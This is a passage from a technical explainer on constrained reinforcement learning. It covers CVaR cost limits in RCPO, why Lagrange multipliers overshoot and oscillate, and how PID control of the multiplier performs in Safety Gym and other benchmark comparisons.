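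Discounting complicates both versions. If J is an undiscounted total, the penalty at step t must be divided by γ^t to cancel the discount, as Jiang and colleagues do. At γ = 0.99, this multiplies the penalty by about 150 at step 500, which can make the critic's targets very large. Chow and colleagues discount J and rescale s at every step, which gives the correct total for their definition of the constraint cost.

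### Why the policy should see the accumulated cost

The augmented state does more than help the critic. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, compared two kinds of policy in a ten-step task where the more rewarding option also costs more. One kind chooses between the options with the same probabilities at every visit to a state. The other also takes into account how high the accumulated cost is relative to its usual distribution. They searched for the best policy of each kind by brute force, with a limit of 15 on the average cost of all episodes, the worst half or the worst tenth:

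| Limited average | Best reward, fixed probabilities | Best reward, policy sees accumulated cost |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Worst 50% | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| Worst 10% | 9.40 | 13.93 |

Letting the policy see the accumulated cost did not increase the reward under a limit on the mean, but it raised the reward by almost half under a limit on the worst tenth, because the policy could take risks when early costs were low and become cautious when they were high. A version of RCPO that adds the tail penalty but hides the accumulated cost from the policy would lose this advantage, and its critic could not predict the penalty accurately.

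### What would still separate it from the actor-critic of Chow and colleagues?

After the repair, both methods have a critic on the augmented state, a tail penalty, a learned ν and a multiplier updated according to the constraint violation. RCPO also needs a fourth timescale because ν has to adapt faster than the policy.

RCPO also differs in updating λ only after complete episodes, which avoids the weighting error in the step-by-step updates of Chow and colleagues.

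Chow and colleagues prove their theorem for the critic they use, which is a weighted sum of fixed features. RCPO works with neural networks and standard optimisers such as PPO, which are more practical for large tasks but lack a comparable proof.

The assumption behind Theorem 2 is more natural with the tail penalty, but it can still fail. If ν is always at the VaR, the guiding penalty and the limit are both based on the CVaR, and the theorem would require every local minimum of the CVaR to satisfy the limit. A tail barrier above the limit, like that of the untrained policy in the earlier example, violates this requirement.

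### Has anyone used RCPO with a CVaR limit?

As of October 2026, no published work appears to use RCPO itself with a CVaR limit. Recent applications use it to constrain expected costs. For example, *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) describes RCPO as a way to keep cumulative climate violations near a threshold, with a λ update that follows the expected violation. Yang and colleagues cite RCPO only as a method for expected costs.

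The most similar method is that of Jiang and colleagues, which combines reward penalties with the accumulated cost. They argue that a Lagrangian method needlessly penalises episodes that respect the limit. In their example, the cost limit is 4. The only safe path has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, while the alternatives have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5. If λ times the cost is subtracted from every path's reward, the safe path scores highest only when λ exceeds 2.5. If only the violating paths are penalised, λ needs to exceed only 1.

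Their version of a CVaR constraint limits the expected excess over a fixed threshold c_max, E[(J − c_max)+] ≤ b, whereas the one used here has a learned ν. The designer does not choose b. For each λ, their theorem shows only that some b exists for which the resulting policy is optimal, and that this b approaches zero as λ grows. The constraint does bound the CVaR, because H(c_max) is never below the CVaR. For example, with α = 0.9, c_max = 6 and b = 0.2, the CVaR is at most 6 + 0.2/0.1 = 8. But the designer would have to measure b after training to compute this bound.

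In the general description of the algorithm, λ starts high and shrinks by 5% when the highest recent cost is within the threshold, down to a floor. Otherwise it stays the same, so it does not follow the violation here either. This avoids the runaway λ of the two-policy example, but λ also cannot rise if it starts too low.

Two methods from 2025 combine PPO with a learned VaR parameter. Lee and colleagues' method penalises the reward with λ, as RCPO does, but it limits the CVaR of single steps and so needs no augmented state. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) constrains the CVaR of a four-legged robot's return. It updates λ and the VaR parameter using the Lagrangian gradients, but changes the policy update because following the original policy gradient directly proved fragile in practice. The new update adds a Lagrangian term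 to PPO's objective and clips it, which limits how far one batch of tail episodes can move the policy.

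## Why does the multiplier overshoot and oscillate?

The multiplier overshoots because it is a running sum. Apart from the floor at zero, λ equals its starting value plus the step size, K_I, times the sum of all past violations. It keeps rising as long as the policy exceeds the limit, even if the violation is shrinking fast, so it peaks just as the policy reaches the limit. It falls only while the policy is more cautious than the limit requires.

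*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this rule as integral control, a standard engineering technique. A heater that worked this way would set its output by the accumulated temperature shortfall, so in a cold house its output would be highest just as the rooms became warm enough.

A long violation at the start of training makes the overshoot worse. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) explains that an agent usually has to learn the task before it can satisfy the constraint, and λ can become very large in the meantime. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum of past violations with a weighted average that gradually discounts old ones. This prevents the build-up, but the average tends to zero when the violation does, so it cannot hold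 λ at the positive value that a tight limit usually needs.

### The equations of Platt and Barr

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, showed that a multiplier and the variables it controls behave like a weight on a spring. Let x stand for the policy parameters, f(x) for the objective cost and g(x) for the constraint violation. If the steps are small, training approximately follows

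x′ = −∇f(x) − λ∇g(x)

λ′ = K_I g(x),

where a prime denotes the rate of change over training time. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second for λ′ gives

x″ + A x′ + K_I g(x)∇g(x) = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

The last term is the spring force, which pulls x towards the limit. The damping matrix A acts like friction. It consists of second derivatives, so the damping comes entirely from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. The equations describe an equality constraint, but an upper limit behaves the same way as long as λ stays positive.

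Platt and Barr prove convergence by tracking the total energy ½‖x′‖² + ½K_I g², which changes at the rate −x′ᵀAx′. If A is positive definite and the variables stay bounded, the energy falls to zero and x settles on the constraint. If A is zero, the energy stays constant and the oscillation continues indefinitely. Platt and Barr saw undamped oscillations in a decoding task with a linear objective, and removed them by adding a quadratic penalty on the constraint violation.

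### A worked example

Suppose x is the clearance in metres that a robot keeps from the shelves. Clearance costs 0.05x² in delivery time, and the limit requires x = 1. The violation is 1 − x, so training follows

x′ = −0.1x + λ

λ′ = K_I(1 − x).

Both variables start at zero and should settle at x = 1 and λ = 0.1. Combining the equations gives x″ + 0.1x′ + K_I(x − 1) = 0. The damping ratio, which compares the friction with the amount needed to prevent oscillation, is 0.1/(2√K_I). For K_I = 0.04 it is 0.25, and the run passes through these points:

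| Time | x | λ | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Training starts |
| 9.4 | 1 | 0.225 | The violation ends and λ peaks |
| 16.2 | 1.44 | 0.144 | Clearance peaks |
| 25.6 | 1 | 0.045 | The excess clearance ends and λ is at its lowest |
| 32.4 | 0.80 | 0.080 | The new violation peaks |

When the robot first reaches the required clearance, λ is more than twice its final value. The clearance overshoots by 44%, and each cycle takes about 32 time units. λ never reaches zero after the start, so the run would be the same if the limit only required x ≥ 1.

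With K_I = 0.0025, the damping ratio is 1 and there is no overshoot. But x takes about 95 time units to settle within 5% of the limit, compared with 54 for K_I = 0.04. The total violation is also much larger. Since λ has to rise from 0 to 0.1, the accumulated violation must be 0.1/0.0025 = 40, whereas the periods of violation for K_I = 0.04 add up to only about 8. A smooth approach to the limit can therefore be less safe during training than an oscillating one.

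Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, derive the general condition for one variable and one constraint. Oscillation begins when K_I exceeds h²/(4a²), where h is the curvature of the objective and a is the slope of the constraint. Here that threshold is 0.0025. The convergence proofs rely on timescale separation, which keeps slowing λ relative to the policy, so K_I eventually falls below the threshold. With constant step sizes, K_I may stay above it.

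The order of the updates also affects the oscillation. Algorithm 1 of Chow and colleagues computes the new policy and the new λ from the old values of both. With one such update per time unit, the oscillation at K_I = 0.04 shrinks by 3% per update, compared with 5% from the smooth equations, and it grows if K_I exceeds 0.1. If the program updates λ first and uses the new value in the policy step, the oscillation shrinks by 5% per update, even at K_I = 1. Sohrabi and colleagues recommend this alternating order, which needs no extra measurement of the constraint.

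Momentum tends to worsen the overshoot and oscillation because it carries part of each step over into the next, so the multiplier λ keeps rising quickly while the constraint violation is already shrinking.

### Why can a larger K_I shrink the oscillations?

In the example, a larger K_I causes more overshoot, but when Stooke and colleagues raised K_I in a simulated robot task, the cost oscillations became shorter and smaller. The results differ because they start from different errors.

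Without damping, the equations keep the quantity

(λ − λ\*)² + K_I(x − x\*)²

constant, where x\* and λ\* are the values at the saddle point. If x is correct but λ is off by e, the error in λ turns into a swing of e/√K_I in x. A larger K_I corrects λ before x can move far. An initial error in x, by contrast, produces a swing of at least the same size for every K_I. The damped example shows both effects:

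| K_I | Overshoot from x = 0, λ = 0 | Largest swing in x from x = 1, λ = 0.2 | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | None | 0.74 | No oscillation |
| 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 6.3 |

In deep reinforcement learning, the correct λ keeps changing during training, because the pressure on costs shifts as the agent discovers new ways to earn reward. Each change creates a new error in λ. This probably explains why a larger K_I helped in the robot task, although Stooke and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of error.

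In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead handle the initial error by starting the target at the policy's current cost and tightening it smoothly towards the limit, so λ does not have to respond to the whole gap at once.

Noise limits how large K_I can usefully be. Suppose the program measures the violation once per time unit, with independent errors of standard deviation σ. In the damped example, x then fluctuates with a standard deviation of about σ√(K_I/0.2), which is 0.11σ for K_I = 0.0025 and 0.45σ for K_I = 0.04. Raising K_I reduces the swings caused by a wrong λ but increases those caused by noise. Stooke and colleagues found that a very large K_I made λ jump between extremes and reduced the reward.

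### What does a tail limit add?

A CVaR limit makes the measured violation noisier. Suppose α = 0.95 and each batch contains 100 episodes, so five are in the tail. If the constraint cost is exponentially distributed with a mean of 2, the VaR is about 6 and the CVaR about 8, so the policy just meets a limit of 8.

About one batch in eight has at most two episodes above the VaR, and about one in eight has at least eight. The formula for H divides the average excess by 0.05, so a single episode with a cost of 16 adds (16 − 6)/(100 × 0.05) = 2 to the measured CVaR but only 0.16 to the measured mean. The standard deviation between batches is about 1.25 for H(6) and 0.2 for the mean, partly because the CVaR is four times the mean. As percentages of the CVaR and the mean, the standard deviations are 16% and 10%, but the gap widens if extreme costs are more common than in an exponential distribution.

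This noise rules out dual restarts, a simple cure for overshoot that sets λ to zero as soon as the constraint appears to hold with room to spare. Sohrabi and colleagues warn that noisy estimates can trigger a restart by mistake. If the true CVaR in this example were 9, roughly a quarter of batches would give an estimate below 8, and each would set λ to zero.

The CVaR estimate is biased as well as noisy, because refitting ν to each batch makes it too low on average, as explained earlier. For the exponential distribution, the true CVaR is 7.99, but the estimate averages 7.81 with 100 episodes per batch and 7.20 with 20, where it is just the highest cost in the batch. λ would stop rising when the average estimate reached 8, but the true CVaR would then be about 8.2 with 100 episodes and 8.9 with 20.

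The estimate is too high on average when ν is fixed before the batch, as in the algorithm of Chow and colleagues. The bias is small when ν is near the VaR but reaches 1.4 at ν = 4 and 0.7 at ν = 8.

When ν lags behind the policy, this upward bias makes λ fall too slowly and rise too fast. If the policy improves and the mean cost falls from 2 to 1, the CVaR is now 4, but if ν is still 6, H is 6.05. The measured slack is then 1.95 instead of 4, so λ falls at half the speed it should. If the mean cost rises to 3 instead, the CVaR is 12 but H(6) is 14.1, so λ rises about 50% too fast.

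Averaging the violation over several batches reduces the noise but adds another delay. Suppose λ in the clearance example responds to an exponential moving average of the violation. For K_I = 0.04, a standard stability test shows that the oscillation grows if the time constant of the average exceeds 3.3 time units, about a tenth of a cycle. For K_I = 0.0025, no time constant makes the oscillation grow. A designer who smooths a tail estimate may therefore have to slow λ down as well.

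The CVaR limit also changes the strength of the feedback. In Sohrabi and colleagues' condition, K_I is multiplied by the square of the constraint's slope. In the exponential case, the CVaR changes four times as much as the mean, so a step size tuned for a limit on the mean acts as if it were 16 times larger until K_I is retuned.

A loss of damping is harder to correct. Suppose the robot takes a risky route with probability p and a safe one otherwise. The risky route causes damage spread uniformly between 0 and 20, and the safe route causes none. The mean damage is 10p, which has the same slope everywhere. At α = 0.9 and for p above 0.1, the CVaR is 20 − 1/p. Its slope rises from 4 at p = 0.5 to 25 at p = 0.2, so the push towards safety strengthens as the policy becomes safer. This curvature makes a negative contribution to A in Platt and Barr's equations.

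### How can one tell the causes apart?

A cost curve that rises and falls does not by itself show that λ is overshooting. The possible causes leave different traces:

| Cause | What the training curves show | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in the running sum | λ follows the violation about a quarter of a cycle later | A smaller K_I lengthens the cycle, and removes it if there is enough damping |
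| λ too slow | A long violation without a cycle | A larger K_I |
| Sampling noise | The measured cost varies even when the policy is frozen | Larger batches |
| Biased tail estimate | The true CVaR settles above or below the limit | Larger batches if ν is refitted, faster tracking if ν lags |
| Duality gap | The policy jumps between different behaviours while λ stays near one value | Persists for every K_I under exact minimisation |

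A smaller K_I would eliminate an overshoot caused by a fast multiplier. In the earlier two-policy example of a duality gap, however, it keeps λ in a narrower band around 0.1, but the CVaR still jumps between 0 and 10.

Noise and delay are harder to separate, because random errors keep restarting an oscillation that would otherwise die out. The multiplier then cycles irregularly, with roughly the period that the equations predict. Repeatedly measuring the cost of a frozen policy shows how much of the variation is noise.

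Experiments confirm that oscillation can occur without noise. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* describes a circuit based on Platt and Barr's method. When its designers strengthened the constraint forces, the circuit's voltages oscillated around the required value before settling. Sohrabi and colleagues trained a simple classifier under 70 constraints that were exact functions of its weights, and the multipliers oscillated under every standard optimiser they tried. They also limited each layer of an image classifier to 30% of its full density. Gradient ascent on λ left the layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, and the classifier was less accurate than one trained with a better-damped multiplier.

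Few experiments have measured these oscillations under CVaR constraints. The oscillations that Lee and colleagues saw arose with a constraint on each step rather than on whole episodes. In *Saute RL* (2022), none of the Lagrangian algorithms converged on a simulated reaching task. The comparison included a CVaR version, but the paper reports costs and rewards, not how λ changed during training. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to vary α and measure how the oscillation changes. The effects of tail noise, bias, a lagging ν and lost damping described above are therefore inferences from the equations.

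Such an experiment would need a limit well inside the range of possible costs. *ReLOAD* (2023) explains that limits at the edge of the range rarely cause oscillation, because the multiplier moves in only one direction. In Lee and colleagues' navigation tasks, the limit was 0 and costs were never negative, so λ could not fall.

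## How does PID control of the multiplier work, and how much does it help?

A PID controller sets the multiplier λ from three quantities: the current violation (P), the running sum of past violations (I) and the latest increase in cost (D). Gradient ascent uses only the running sum, so λ is still high when the policy reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues added the other two terms, which damped the oscillations over a wide range of step sizes in their simulated robot tasks. Later comparisons are less favourable, and the benefit seems to depend heavily on how well the gains (the weights on the three terms) suit the task.

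### The update rule

At each iteration, the algorithm measures the average cost of recent episodes and computes

Δ = cost − d

I ← (I + Δ)+

∂ = (cost − previous cost)+

λ = (K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)+

where (·)+ replaces a negative value with zero. The designer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Suppose that the limit is 8, the gains are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the sum I starts at zero and the previous cost was 10:

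| Cost | Δ | I | ∂ | λ, integral only | λ, all three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 7 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With the integral term alone, λ peaks in the third row, when the cost has already fallen from 12 to 9. With all three terms, λ peaks at the same time as the cost. In the fourth row, the policy is within the limit, so the proportional term is negative and brings λ below the integral term. In the last row, the cost is still within the limit but rising, so the derivative term raises λ before any violation.

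The clip on I keeps the sum from going negative during safe periods. If the cost stayed at 3 for 100 iterations, an unclipped sum would fall to −500, and a later violation of 2 would have to last 250 iterations to bring it back to zero. The clip on ∂ keeps the derivative term from reducing λ when the cost falls. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is gradient ascent from λ = 0.

The printed algorithm initialises the previous cost to zero, so the first ∂ equals the whole initial cost. Initialising the previous cost to the first measured cost instead avoids this spike.

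### What the proportional term does to the oscillation

Return to the robot that must keep 1 metre from the shelves, with K_I = 0.04. The proportional term is K_P(1 − x), and the combined equation becomes

x″ + (0.1 + K_P)x′ + K_I(x − 1) = 0.

K_P adds directly to the friction. At K_P = 0.3 the damping ratio rises from 0.25 to 1:

| | K_P = 0 | K_P = 0.3 | K_P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot in clearance | 44% | 2.5% | none |
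| λ when the clearance first reaches 1 | 0.225 | 0.114 | never reaches it exactly |
| Time to settle within 5% | 54 | 8 | 6 |
| Time to settle within 1% | 86 | 25 | 48 |
| Total violation | 8 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

A small overshoot remains at K_P = 0.3 because λ starts at 0.3 rather than zero, which gives the clearance an initial speed. Raising K_P to 1 removes the overshoot but makes the last part of the approach slow. The clearance reaches 0.93 after four time units, when the proportional term has almost vanished and the integral has hardly grown. Whatever K_P is, the integral must accumulate a violation of 0.1/0.04 = 2.5 to hold λ at its final value of 0.1.

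The integral term is still necessary. With K_P = 0.3 and no integral term, the clearance would settle at 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75, because the proportional term keeps λ above zero only while the constraint is violated.

Stooke and colleagues show that, for a policy with many parameters, the proportional term adds K_P∇g∇gᵀ to Platt and Barr's damping matrix A. This addition cannot reduce the damping in any direction. Platt and Barr's quadratic penalty adds the same matrix plus a multiple of the constraint's curvature, which can be negative. The penalty also changes the policy's objective, whereas PID control changes only how the algorithm computes λ.

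This also explains why momentum makes matters worse. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that gradient ascent with momentum is a form of PI control with smoothing, in which positive momentum gives a negative K_P. In the clearance example, a step size of 0.02 with a momentum coefficient of 0.5 gives K_I = 0.04 and K_P = −0.04. If we ignore the smoothing, the friction falls from 0.1 to 0.06.

### When does the derivative term help?

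The derivative term, by contrast, adds inertia. While the clearance is shrinking, the cost is rising, and the term multiplies x″ in the equation by 1 + K_D. This makes the clearance slower to change, but also harder to stop once it is moving.

Whether the derivative term helps depends on where the policy starts. If the robot starts with a clearance of 2 metres and λ = 0, the objective draws it towards the shelves, and with integral control alone it goes 0.36 metres past the limit. Adding K_D = 1 halves the speed of approach and reduces the overshoot to 0.28 metres. But if the robot starts from zero, as before, and overshoots to 1.44, the derivative term makes the return slightly worse. The clearance falls to 0.75 with K_D = 1, compared with 0.80 under integral control alone, because the slower return gives the integral more time to shrink and less of it is left when the robot reaches the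 limit.

The derivative term is therefore most useful when the cost approaches the limit from below and the integral is zero. The proportional term is negative there, so a large K_P can cancel the derivative term. If the cost is 3 below the limit and K_P = 0.2, the proportional term is −0.6. With K_D = 0.3, an increase of 1 in the cost adds only 0.3, so λ stays at zero. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may be prone to instability.

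### Changes to the policy update

A controller that moves λ quickly creates two problems for the policy. The first is that one update can change the policy too much, because a large λ makes the gradient of the penalised objective large. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole gradient by 1 + λ, which gives the original objective a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 the two weights are equal, and at λ = 99 they are 0.01 and 0.99. For a fixed λ, this scaling does not change which policy is best.

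The second problem is that RCPO trains one critic on the penalised reward r − λc, so the critic's estimates go out of date whenever λ changes. Stooke and colleagues train one critic for the reward and another for the cost, and combine the two estimates using the current λ. If λ jumps from 0.6 to 2.0, as in the first table, the jump doesn't make either critic's estimates out of date.

They also address the dependence of λ on units, which affects all three gains: if the rewards grow tenfold, the gains must too. To avoid this, they multiply the cost gradient by

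β = ‖reward gradient‖ / ‖cost gradient‖.

At a constrained optimum where the limit is tight, the reward gradient equals the correct multiplier times the cost gradient. β therefore equals that multiplier, and the controller's λ should settle at 1 whatever the units of reward and cost.

The test of β used a simple navigation task with the rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without β, the three runs differed as if the gains had been changed by the same factors, but with β the learning curves were nearly identical. An alternative ratio, which compared how much each objective would change the policy's action probabilities, also worked but gave less uniform results.

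### The Safety Gym experiments

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves around an arena to reach goals or press buttons. Hazards lie at random positions, often on the way to the goal, and contact with one adds to the cost. Episodes last 1,000 steps. Stooke and colleagues built their controller on PPO and called the result constraint-controlled PPO. They used four tasks:

| Task | Robot | Cost limit |
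|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Simple point robot | 25 |
| CarButton1 | Wheeled car | 50 |
| DoggoGoal2 | Four-legged robot with 12 joints | 50 |
| DoggoButton1 | Four-legged robot with 12 joints | 200 |

In each task they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude and combined every value with K_P = 0, 0.25 or 1. They judged each setting by its final return and the sum of all violations during training, both averaged over four runs. The sum matters because a policy that ends within the limit may have broken it for most of the run.

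Adding a proportional term reduced the summed violation in all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. Above that value, the fast integral term dominated and K_P made little difference. On DoggoGoal2, PI control reached combinations of high return and low violation that integral control alone did not reach at any K_I. A proportional term therefore reduces the risk when the right K_I is unknown.

On DoggoButton1, return was clearly lower at a high K_I. At K_I = 0.1 without a proportional term, the policy alternated between pursuing reward and avoiding cost. At K_I = 0.001 with a proportional term, λ was fairly steady and the return stayed high.

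Stooke and colleagues tested the derivative term separately. On DoggoButton1, it removed the overshoot that remained under both I and PI control. On two other tasks, they raised the cost limit after five million steps, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. The derivative term made the cost rise more gradually towards the new limit and reduced the overshoot. In both tests, the cost approached the new limit from below, the favourable case in the clearance example.

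The results are good evidence that damping λ works, since the same pattern appears in four tasks and over many gains. But Stooke and colleagues ran each setting only four times and chose the gains by hand. They left a rigorous analysis of the new terms, and of how to choose their coefficients, to future work. They also constrained the expected cost rather than its tail.

### PI control outside reinforcement learning

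Sohrabi and colleagues dropped the derivative term and tested PI control on classification problems, where the constraint is easier to measure. Their proportional term can use an exponential moving average of the violation. They tuned each method on a small classifier with exact constraints, and only PI control brought the multipliers to their correct values. It needed a K_P of at least 1, and larger values widened the range of K_I that worked.

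Gradient ascent had thinned out the image classifier's layers far too much. PI control with a single K_P of 8 left every layer between 1.7 percentage points below the limit and 0.1 above it. Test accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 84.1% for gradient ascent. When K_P was too large, the constraint was still violated at the end of training, much as K_P = 1 slows the final approach in the clearance example. The overshoot falls steadily as K_P rises, so a designer can find a good value by repeatedly halving the search interval. For K_I, Sohrabi and colleagues suggest choosing a large K_P first and then trying values around a step size that works for gradient ascent.

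The third task was to predict income while giving ten demographic groups equal rates of positive predictions. Gradient ascent was already a strong baseline. PI control without smoothing made the multipliers unstable, because the proportional term passed on noise in the measured constraint violations. With heavy smoothing, PI control reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, against 89% for gradient ascent, but both methods ended with the same largest violation of about 1.7%.

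### Adapting the policy's step size

In *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) adjust the policy's step size as λ changes. They first compared step sizes at fixed values of λ on a task with a simulated car. A step size of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 at λ = 1, but 0.0003 worked better at λ = 5. This is because the Lagrangian can curve more sharply when λ is large, so a safe step must be smaller.

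Chen and colleagues' practical rules set the step size to H₁/(λ + H₂) or H₁/(λ + H₂)², where H₁ and H₂ are constants. For plain gradient steps, the first rule with H₂ = 1 has the same effect as dividing the gradient by 1 + λ. Their proof behind the rules assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the policy parameters, which they concede is generally false in reinforcement learning.

Across four tasks, both rules beat every constant step size in two and roughly matched the best one in the other two, with the same H₁ and H₂ throughout. In a further test on the car task, with the step sizes scaled by factors from 0.2 to 4, the average return was 514 for constant steps, 529 for the first rule and 531 for the second. The corresponding average costs were 9.0, 11.0 and 9.9, so the first rule exceeded the limit of 10 on average.

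Chen and colleagues used a PID controller for λ, with a software library's default gains, and varied only the step size. Their experiments therefore do not compare adaptive steps with PID control. The method adds adaptive steps to PID control, which brings the number of constants to five.

### Where PID control lost

A less favourable result comes from Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*. They compared twelve algorithms on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 25, five runs per task and ten million steps per run. Their own method, constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO), adds a correction to the policy update whenever the policy violates the limit. These are the final returns, with the cost in brackets:

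| Task | PPO with gradient ascent on λ | Constraint-controlled PPO (PID) | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| PointButton | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| CarButton | 0.5 (25.8) | −1.4 (32.7) | 0.7 (23.4) |
| Ant | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) | 6,497 (18.0) |
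| HalfCheetah | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| Swimmer | 64 (30.5) | 67 (24.7) | 91 (4.8) |

In the five locomotion tasks, PID control did as well as gradient ascent or better, and on HalfCheetah it also clearly beat CSPO. In the four navigation tasks it did worse than gradient ascent, and in three of them it lost most of the return. Stooke and colleagues had kept returns high with PI control in the same kind of task, navigation around hazards, and under the same limit in PointGoal. Belouadah and colleagues give no K_P, K_I or K_D in their table of training parameters, so badly chosen gains may be responsible. Stooke and colleagues also trained a different network, for 40 million steps in their longest reported run. The safest reading is that PID gains do not transfer reliably from one set-up to another.

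PID does better on recovery time. After a violation, it brought the cost back within the limit faster than gradient ascent in seven of the nine tasks. On Ant, for example, PID took 8.9 epochs and gradient ascent took 14.0. PID also recorded more violations than gradient ascent in seven of the nine tasks. Faster recovery and more violations can occur together because a controller that holds the average cost right at the limit will exceed it in about half of all noisy measurements. CSPO recovered faster than PID in all nine tasks.

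CSPO is closely related to proportional control. Its correction has the same effect as adding

κ × violation / ‖cost gradient‖²

to λ while the policy is over the limit, where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. This is a proportional term whose gain adjusts to how strongly the constraint responds to the policy. In the clearance equation, friction grows with K_P times the square of the constraint's slope, so dividing by that square makes the added friction equal to κ whatever the slope. The method still needs tuning. Belouadah and colleagues used κ = 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion, and an automatic schedule held the limit about as well but did not consistently improve the return.

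Other recent work also tries to improve on PID. Zhang and colleagues present a broader family of controllers that includes PID as a special case, and attribute PID's remaining oscillations to delay and sensitivity to its gains. They report 74% fewer violations in the best case. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that PID stabilises λ but requires extra tuning. Like CSPO, it moves the correction into the policy update, but it applies the correction on both sides of the limit, so a policy with slack also moves towards the boundary.

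### Does controlling the mean control the tail?

*Saute RL* provides one of the few comparisons that report more than the average cost. On a task in which a car must reach a goal, these were the costs of episodes during training:

| Method | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Gradient ascent on λ | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID control of λ | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
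| CVaR constraint | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |

PID control had a lower mean than gradient ascent, but its 99th percentile was higher than both gradient ascent's and that of the run without a constraint. The 99th percentile is based on few episodes, so the size of the difference may be partly due to chance. Across all the tasks, the paper found no significant difference between PID control and gradient ascent, even after considerable tuning. Still, the table gives no reason to expect that controlling the mean better will also lower the tail, which requires giving the controller a measure of the tail.

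### Feeding a CVaR to the controller

The experiments of Stooke, Chen and Belouadah all limit an expected cost, so we have to work out from the equations how the same controller behaves when it receives a CVaR instead.

The natural input to the PID controller is H(ν) − d, the constraint violation that Chow and colleagues use to update λ. The constraint-cost critic then takes the augmented state and estimates the tail cost (−s)+/(1 − α), without the factor λ, so it stays valid when λ jumps and becomes outdated only when ν changes. Dividing the gradient by 1 + λ helps less than before, because the factor 1/(1 − α) still magnifies the penalty on each tail episode.

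When ν lags behind the policy, H can rise more than the CVaR does and fall less. The resulting errors affect the proportional term immediately but disappear from it once ν catches up. The integral term accumulates them while ν lags, and the accumulated error must be offset later. The derivative term overreacts to a real increase in the CVaR, and it can also raise λ when ν has moved but the policy has not changed. A simple remedy is to keep the previous batch's episode costs and evaluate both batches at the same ν before taking the difference.

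Noise is the larger difficulty. In the earlier example with exponentially distributed costs, the standard deviation between batches was about 1.25 for H(6) and 0.2 for the mean. The integral term averages such errors over many batches, but the proportional term passes each one directly to λ. In the clearance example, setting K_P = 0.3 raises the immediate weight of a measurement error in λ from 0.04 to 0.34. The extra friction offsets much of this, so the clearance fluctuates about as much as before, but the multiplier is far more erratic.

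Noise affects the derivative term most. Subtracting one noisy measurement from another raises the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.4, and the clip then keeps only the positive differences. Even if the policy never changes, ∂ is positive after about half of all batches and averages about 0.56 standard deviations of a single measurement. This adds an average of about 0.7 × K_D to λ under the CVaR limit, compared with 0.1 × K_D under a limit on the mean. The integral can usually compensate by settling at a lower value. But if the correct λ is smaller than the added amount, the integral reaches zero and the policy ends up more cautious than the limit requires.

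Stooke and colleagues needed heavy smoothing even for an average cost. Their moving averages gave each new measurement a weight of 5% for the proportional term and 10% for the derivative term. The derivative term also compared smoothed costs 15 iterations apart. If the errors in successive batches are independent, the smoothing and the longer gap together reduce the derivative term's response to noise to about a fifth. Each iteration collected 13,312 steps, or about 13 complete episodes. At α = 0.95 that is less than one tail episode per iteration on average, so a CVaR controller would need larger batches or even more smoothing.

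Smoothing the proportional term increases overshoot. In the clearance example, averaging this term over 5 time units raises the overshoot from 2.5% to about 29%, which is still better than integral control alone. It is also safer than averaging the whole violation, because the integral term still receives the current measurement. Averaging the whole violation at the same setting makes the oscillation grow.

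The three terms need not use the same estimate of the tail. The integral stops changing only when its input averages zero, so that input determines where the CVaR settles. The integral should therefore receive the least biased estimate available, even if it is noisy. A constant bias in the proportional term matters much less, because the integral compensates for it unless the integral has reached zero. One could give the proportional term a smoother estimate from older episodes, or a CVaR refitted to each batch, and reserve H(ν) with a fast-moving ν for the integral. The refitted CVaR is biased downward, and smoothing does not remove that bias.

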